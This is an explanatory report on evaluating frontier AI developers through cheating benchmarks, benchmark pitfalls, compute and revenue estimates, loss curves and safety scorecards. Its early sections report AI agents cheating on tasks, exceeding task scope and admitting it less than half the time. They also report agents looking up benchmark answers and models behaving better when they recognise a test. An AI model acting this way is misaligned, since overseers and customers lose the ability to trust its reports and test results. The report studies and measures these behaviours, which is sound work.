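A capable model can still be unsafe to use if it cheats when a task gets difficult. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

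The gap between the best and worst models is too large for chance to explain, but the order near the top is less certain. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Replacing that one scenario could change its rank. An analyst should look at the results for each scenario before telling a customer that one leading model is more honest than another.

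AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks and used another AI model to check their records for cheating. Because the checker can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as minimums. All five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models admitted doing wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A customer therefore cannot rely on asking an agent whether it followed the rules.

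Testers cannot compare AISI's rate with Gray Swan's, because the tasks, rules and models all differ. Repeated results from one tester are more informative because they can show whether a developer's models are improving. The tester would need to reuse some scenarios without changing them, and keep them secret so that developers could not train on them.

### How tests go wrong

**Saturation.** When a test becomes too easy, scores bunch together near the top. If two models are 10 ECI points apart and a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 has a difficulty midway between them, their scores differ by about 24 percentage points. If the benchmark is 40 ECI points easier, the difference shrinks to less than 2 percentage points, which mistakes in the answer key could hide. A very wide confidence interval, like METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, is another sign that the tasks have become too easy. New benchmarks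 have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues suspect their method overstates the difficulty of the hardest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

**Training on the answers.** A model that has seen a test's answers in training does better on that test than on fresh questions of the same difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little sign of this effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who let anyone download their models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

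Agents can also find the answers during the test, which the final scores would not show. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) read records of agents attempting 40 hacking tasks from a public benchmark. It found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks, and o3 one, using solutions they found online. In another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix old software bugs that programmers have since fixed, so they can look up the fix in newer versions of the code.

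**Selective submission.** Developers can game a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent random errors, the best one would look about two standard errors better than it was, or about 20 rating points if the standard error was 10.

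The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 openly downloadable models together received less than a third. A developer can use this data to tune its models to voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the site, and the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But there is also evidence from outside the study that selection matters. Meta had promoted the rating of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, and the version it released ranked below rivals that were months old.

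**Models that recognise a test.** A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, as drivers do near a speed camera. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) gave models a mix of records from tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more test-like about 83% of the time. Recognising a test matters most when the test is of conduct. Testers can look for mentions of the test in a model's visible reasoning, but a model can notice a test without writing that down. They can also make the same scenario more realistic in steps and see whether the model cheats more.

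A model's benchmark score can depend on how it is tested. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version that customers could buy, and it scored about 10%. Both scores could be accurate, because OpenAI may have let the model reason for longer, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model was not identical to the earlier one.

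Readers can't easily tell from a single published score which settings were used or whether results were reported selectively, so someone has to examine the benchmarks as well as the models. In Stewart's October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks.

### The models outsiders cannot test

Outside testers can reach only released models, but developers use stronger ones internally before release. Three cases give an idea of how long the gap lasts. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, and released it to the public about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024 and released the model nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos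 Preview on 24 February 2026, and on 7 April the company opened the model to selected organisations only.

These gaps start at different points, so they are only roughly comparable. For example, OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it. At 14 ECI points a year, a six-week gap amounts to less than 2 points, which is within the uncertainty of most scores. A seven-month gap amounts to about 8 points, enough for customers to notice the difference between models. With the best released model at 174, a reasonable guess is that the best unreleased one would score between 176 and 182.

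That guess assumes steady progress and a gap no longer than in the past. Nolan reported that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model, which could make the gap longer. Mills's sources described internal models as far more powerful than public ones, which suggests the top of the range or beyond. The index also covers only ability, and an unreleased model might cheat much more often than the released version because the developer may not have finished its safety training.

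Developers sometimes publish scores for models that outsiders cannot use. Starting with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system cards have included its own version of the ECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the results only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart. Independent evaluators cannot check such numbers before release unless they have inside access, as METR has had at Anthropic.

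Once a developer releases a model, outside testers can check some of its reported scores by rerunning the public benchmarks at the stated settings and publishing any differences. After several releases, the size of those differences would show how far to trust the next scores the developer reports.

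## Estimating a developer's compute and finances

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, but not how much the developer spent on it or how long the developer can keep spending. Training compute also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to define frontier models. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so analysts estimate it from things that are harder to hide, such as chip purchases and power supplies.

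### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model. Developers split training text into *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a *dense* model uses all of them for every token. For a dense model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models the analyst counts only the active parameters.

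The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the run uses about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

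Both formulas work well when the inputs are public. Meta said in 2024 that its dense model Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure, though Meta probably used the same formula. The hardware formula is a better test. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 16% above Meta's figure.

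When an estimate for a secretive developer is off by a factor of three or four, the error usually comes from the inputs. The inputs are multiplied together, so the one the analyst knows least about matters most. The table shows how the result in the example above changes when one assumption at a time is varied over a plausible range.

| Assumption | Starting value | Plausible range | Resulting compute (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) |
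|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working on the run | 100,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Training time | 90 days | 60 to 120 days | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 |

The number of chips matters most because an outsider may know how many a site holds but not how many were used to train one model. Peak speed is uncertain even when the analyst knows the type of chip. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and developers rarely say which they used. The run would come to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if every guess were at the low end and 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> if every guess were at the high end. The errors will seldom all be in the same direction, but an analyst who reports only "3 × 10<sup>26</sup>"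 leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database of models by how uncertain they are. It expects a "confident" estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

### Counting chips and data centres

Chip sellers' accounts are a good place to start. If a chipmaker reports $30 billion in sales of AI chips and the average price is $30,000, it sold a million chips, or 1.2 million if the average price is $25,000. Analysts then convert different chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

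How chips are converted into computing power can matter more than how many there are. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were faster.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation, it estimates that 16 million were running. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million, at most a quarter of those running. Dividing the chips among developers is harder than counting them, since several developers may rent from the same cloud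 company. Google DeepMind's use is even harder to estimate because it shares chips with the rest of Google. Epoch AI guessed that it used slightly under half of Google's chips.

Data centres provide a separate check. Building permits and local news show where the sites are, and applications for backup generators often list their number and capacity. The size of the electrical substation limits how much power a site can draw. Satellite images show when the buildings go up and how much cooling equipment they have.

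Cooling equipment is useful for estimating a site's power capacity because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If an image shows 200 cooling units that can each remove half a megawatt of heat, the site can run about 100 megawatts of equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the servers and network, that is enough for about 70,000 chips. Epoch AI, which uses this method in its data centre tracker, warns that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate because fans run at different speeds, so this site might hold between 35,000 and 140,000 H100s. A permit or a company statement can narrow the range, but satellite images won't show whose models the chips are training.

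SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel, is the commercial counterpart to Epoch AI. It tracks chip production and individual data centres and sells detailed forecasts to investors and technology companies. It also gets information from industry contacts that isn't in any permit. In July 2023 it published what it said were the secret details of GPT-4, including about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. Using the first formula, those figures give 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. SemiAnalysis also reported that training used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, which gives almost exactly the same result.

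That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because all the numbers came from one article and a source could have calculated some of them from the others. Epoch AI publishes much of its data and methods for free, so critics can find its mistakes. SemiAnalysis has more money for investigation, but most of the detail is available only to paying clients, who have little reason to publish corrections.

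### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, often much less. They also said outsiders had typically guessed too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) covers these statements, which gave analysts a rare chance to check their estimates.

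Vladimir Nesov, one of those outsiders, writes about compute on the forum LessWrong. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov guessed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. If the later Opus 4 models are among those below 10<sup>26</sup>, as Nesov now thinks likely, the guess was at least three times too high for them. Nesov explained what had probably gone wrong when replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The first formula shows how much each change matters.

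| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Computing power, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The estimate fell by a factor of about four. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of two, and the smaller model accounts for the rest. Nesov derives the number of tokens from the number of parameters, so a mistake about the model's size affects the compute estimate twice.

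Nesov had worked out the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the cost of serving customers is a clue to the model's size. But the analyst has to assume how efficiently the chips run. Nesov had assumed 60% to 70% of peak performance and now suspects about 40%. At lower efficiency each operation costs more, so the same total cost implies a smaller model. Nesov had also assumed training in 8-bit numbers and now leans towards 16-bit, which would halve the number of operations the same chips could do in the same time.

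Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the fit does not confirm them, and other combinations would also fit. One forecaster's error also can't show how far off public estimates typically were. By Epoch AI's labels, an error of a factor of four is larger than a "confident" estimate should have, but well within the range for a "likely" one.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, probably among the largest models. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud might each have about 800 billion active parameters, a guess based on the memory of the chips that would run them. At Nesov's revised ratio of 60 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size would need about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nesov also thinks that Mythos and Fable may have exceeded the threshold.

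Counting a developer's chips reveals little about how much compute went into any one model. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments, generating training data and training other models. An analyst who assumed that even a tenth of the chips were training the next flagship for three months would overestimate its compute several times over.

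Kaplan says the figures are low because better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Outsiders had noticed part of this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* found that training compute at the frontier had grown more slowly than one might have expected a year earlier.

The disclosure also makes training compute a less useful number to track. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes both pretraining and later stages of training. But a developer can train a small model on the output of a much larger one, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.8. The small model's compute would then look low even though it depended on a model that took much more. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the disclosure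 supports a position the company already held. That is some reason to treat the disclosure with caution, although a listed company's executives can be sued for misleading investors.

Nesov expects the model whose pretraining Anthropic delayed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A later disclosure could test this prediction.

### Revenue estimates and the securities filing

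Outsiders have done better on revenue, mostly because they start from figures that the companies announce or leak. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $5 billion, up from $1 billion seven months earlier. This can be checked against Anthropic's November 2026 filing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If Epoch AI's figure described July, that is between the $1.25 billion Anthropic would have taken in if sales had then stopped growing and the $1.6 billion it would have taken in if they had kept growing at the same pace.

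"Annualised" revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a full year, which can mislead when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the second. Multiplying the quarter by four gives $68 billion a year. If growth was steady within the quarter, September's revenue was about $6.4 billion, and multiplying that by twelve gives $77 billion. But the growth rates in the filing imply that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion. Analysts can publish very different figures without being wrong, so they need to state the period each figure is based on.

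Analysts also need to know what the company counts as revenue. If a customer buys $100 of a model's services through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer might record $100 in revenue and a $20 cost, while another records $80 in revenue. The first developer's revenue looks 25% higher, even though both made the same sale. Companies have to explain such accounting choices in a filing, but a leaked sales figure usually comes without that explanation.

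Based on You's figure, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly 60% of its revenue in the third quarter. It spent $433 million on them in all of 2023. You finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Filings also include a statement of cash flows, which the analysts who gave Anthropic its private credit rating in June had to estimate.

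But the filing left out a good deal that matters for judging a developer:

- **Training compute.** Analysts learned only in December that most of the year's models had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and they still have no figure for any particular model.
- **The training schedule.** Anthropic announced the delay to its next model eleven days after its shares began trading.
- **Unreleased models.** Anthropic first published scores for its three strongest internal models in December, in a blog post.
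- **Risks to other people.** As Chakravorti complained, Anthropic's IPO filing says little about them.

OpenAI is still private and does not publish quarterly accounts like these, and Google DeepMind's costs are mixed in with Alphabet's, so analysts of both still depend on leaks, partners' accounts and indirect signs such as hiring. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside data on staff numbers, funding and revenue. Several advertisements for power engineers in one region might indicate a planned data centre, and a fall in advertisements for safety researchers would be a reason to ask the company about it. Advertisements are weaker evidence of how many people a company hires, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

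### What loss curves add

In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published a measure that developers had long kept secret. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before later training teaches it to reason and follow instructions. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, then:

loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens in a test text

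A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures on 22 November and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's figures. On OpenAI's test, a fixed sample of its own code, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model scored 0.732.

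*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The gap in loss between Astra and the unreleased model represents a little over two months of progress at the new rate, but about 16 months at the old one. Outsiders who didn't know about the acceleration would therefore have badly misjudged how far ahead the unreleased model was.

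Some of the acceleration may not be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change. OpenAI also may not have corrected for its older models splitting text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so splitting text differently can change the loss even when the model stays the same.

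Anthropic's curve shows a similar recent drop. Its loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. The strongest unreleased model reached 0.225. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. That 6.9-point lead is near the top of the range that past delays between training and release would have suggested.

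Analysts can't use these curves to compare the two companies. Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet the models score only three points apart on Anthropic's index. The gap in loss comes from differences in the test texts and measurement methods.

Loss is also a poor guide to a finished model's capability, because it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. On Anthropic's index, 机器之心 reports, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3, 0.876, but an index score of only 137, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first.

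The loss curves offer an early sign of improvement within one company. If loss falls faster while spending grows at its usual rate, the likely cause is better methods or data. An analyst would need the training compute of each model on the curve to separate the causes properly, and Anthropic did not give those figures.

The measure could also become less reliable if it is used as a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", and it would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. Kaplan similarly worries that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers aren't paying for low pretraining loss.

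### Where the compute goes and who does the research

Anthropic had begun publishing other internal measurements in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

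During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages exclude the chips that serve customers, so the 6% doesn't measure safety's share of Anthropic's total effort. Anthropic also points out that safety research often needs less computing than training does. If research took 50% of the quarter's $10 billion compute bill, 6% of it would be $300 million, and if research took 25%, it would be $150 million. The week could also have been unusual, and the safety percentage depends on whether work that makes a model both safer and more useful counts as safety.

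Publishing the same figure every quarter, with fixed definitions, would be far more useful. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals by type. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, a developer promises to cut its research on new capabilities from 66% of compute to 20%. Auditing with a 6% error would be enough to show that the developer hadn't made the cut, but it might not detect a halving of the safety budget.

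Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. In February the share was below 1%. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

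The rise since February is more informative than the 26% itself, provided Anthropic measured both months in the same way, because the grader is a version of the system it is grading and its scores may be too high or too low. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what it does.

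An analyst can use Anthropic's oversight figures to track how busy its monitors are, but not to estimate how many harmful actions they miss. In August its monitoring software examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week, and people read the 50 or so that it ranks as most urgent. A fall in blocked actions could mean either better behaviour or worse detection.

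Outsiders with access to internal information have begun to check some of these claims, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

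## Grading safety practices from public documents

Most of what developers publish about safety is promises and descriptions, which are harder to compare than figures for compute or revenue. Several non-profits and academic teams have tried to turn this material into scores or letter grades, much as rating agencies do with a borrower's accounts.

### What there is to grade

The main documents are *safety frameworks*, in which a developer explains how it will recognise catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets rules for risk reports and outside review of them, and ends with a log of changes since 2023.

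Developers also publish system cards for new models and, less often, reports on incidents. Some answer questionnaires from outsiders.

Analysts should keep old versions of every framework, because a change in wording can reveal more than the document itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The earlier version defined a danger level as AI that would substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The later version dropped both the example and the dates, so outsiders can no longer tell when a model has reached that level. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind may have kept stricter definitions internally, but it published no reasons for the changes.

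California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and explain any important change to the framework within 30 days. They must report serious incidents to a state office, but the public cannot demand to see those reports. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

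The EU code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must send their frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. None of these laws requires a company to answer an analyst's questionnaire.

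### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and it publishes the index twice a year.

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, the specific practices or results that graders consider. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" means preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

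The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and safety benchmarks. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. One important finding from the survey was that OpenAI's staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished.

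Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They judged each company against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

The domains have equal weight but contain different numbers of indicators, so how much an indicator counts depends on its domain. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, each one in existential safety counts for about 4% of the overall grade, and each one in information sharing for less than 2%.

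Two of the information-sharing indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Readers who disagree with that campaign have reason to discount the second indicator. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, promoted the new grades by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

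### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Only Meta's grade improved, and four companies' grades fell. The best grade for existential safety was a D+. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

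OpenAI's lower grade means little, because its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and another page of the index lists the same score as a C+. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek were larger, since a D requires a score of at least 1.0.

But the institute had changed the assessment by adding two indicators, on military use and major incidents, to the current harms domain. xAI failed that domain, and reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey. Part of the drop in its grade may therefore come from the new indicators and the missing survey answers.

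### Five scorecards compared

| Scorecard | Criteria | Weights | Who scores | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators of practices, harms and openness | Six equal domains; reviewers choose weights within them | Seven outside experts, with evidence from staff | July 2026; twice a year |
| SaferAI's ratings | 65 criteria for safety frameworks | Four equal dimensions; SaferAI sets weights within them | Four researchers | July 2026 |
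| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure | One point each | A team of eight, mostly academics | December 2025; roughly yearly |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Whether 16 companies kept a 2024 promise to publish risk policies | Chosen by the Midas Project | The Midas Project | Grades from February 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions to prevent extreme risks | Chosen by its founder | Zach Stein-Perlman | September 2025 |

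SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores only what a framework commits a company to do. It gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". In the study by Stelling and colleagues, two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it. Together they read about 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the scores. Anthropic came first of twelve companies with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could improve greatly by adopting practices already in use. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

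The Seoul Commitment Tracker had the narrower purpose of grading companies on one promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish risk policies by February 2025. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025) found that ten had not fully done so. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are clearly still active. The transparency index's third edition came out in December 2025, and the fourth is about due. AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman started alone and without funding, had not been updated for nearly ten months when the Summer 2026 index listed it. Its last update predates most of the events that a customer or journalist would now ask about. It is unclear whether the Midas Project still revises its Seoul grades, but the group also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to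 safety policies and apparent violations.

Trackers like Watchtower can respond to a single release without waiting for the next edition of a scorecard. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and had put in its "high" category for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model escaping human control. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods. A tracker can document such a dispute but can't settle what an unclear promise meant.

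### How weights can reverse a ranking

A small change in the dimensions' weights can decide which company ranks first. This is true of SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company led on two of the four dimensions.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Equal weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
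| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 25% | 20% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| **Overall, equal weights** | **34.3%** | **33.3%** | | |
| **Overall, alternative weights** | **32.1%** | **32.6%** | | |

With equal weights, Anthropic scores one point higher than OpenAI. If the first two dimensions together count for more than about 57% of the total instead of 50%, OpenAI scores higher. Either weighting is defensible. The first dimension may deserve more weight because a company can't reduce a risk it has failed to identify, but a careful analysis is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop a release.

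An error in the scores could matter as much as the weights. The study's results table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but its discussion gives 39%. With 39% and equal weights, the two companies would tie.

The AI Safety Index ranking is less sensitive to the choice of weights. Anthropic led five of the six domains, so OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment carried nearly all the weight. Scorecards should include this kind of check with the ranking, and show a tie where a modest change of weights would reverse the order of two companies.

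### Do graders agree?

The scorecards rank companies similarly. Among the eight companies in both the Summer 2026 index and the 2025 transparency index, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Among the five companies in both the Summer 2026 index and SaferAI's study, only Google DeepMind and Meta swap places.

The agreement among the scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks because they share material, so a mistake in one could affect the others. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of topics for its safety frameworks domain, received evidence from SaferAI's staff, and draws on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

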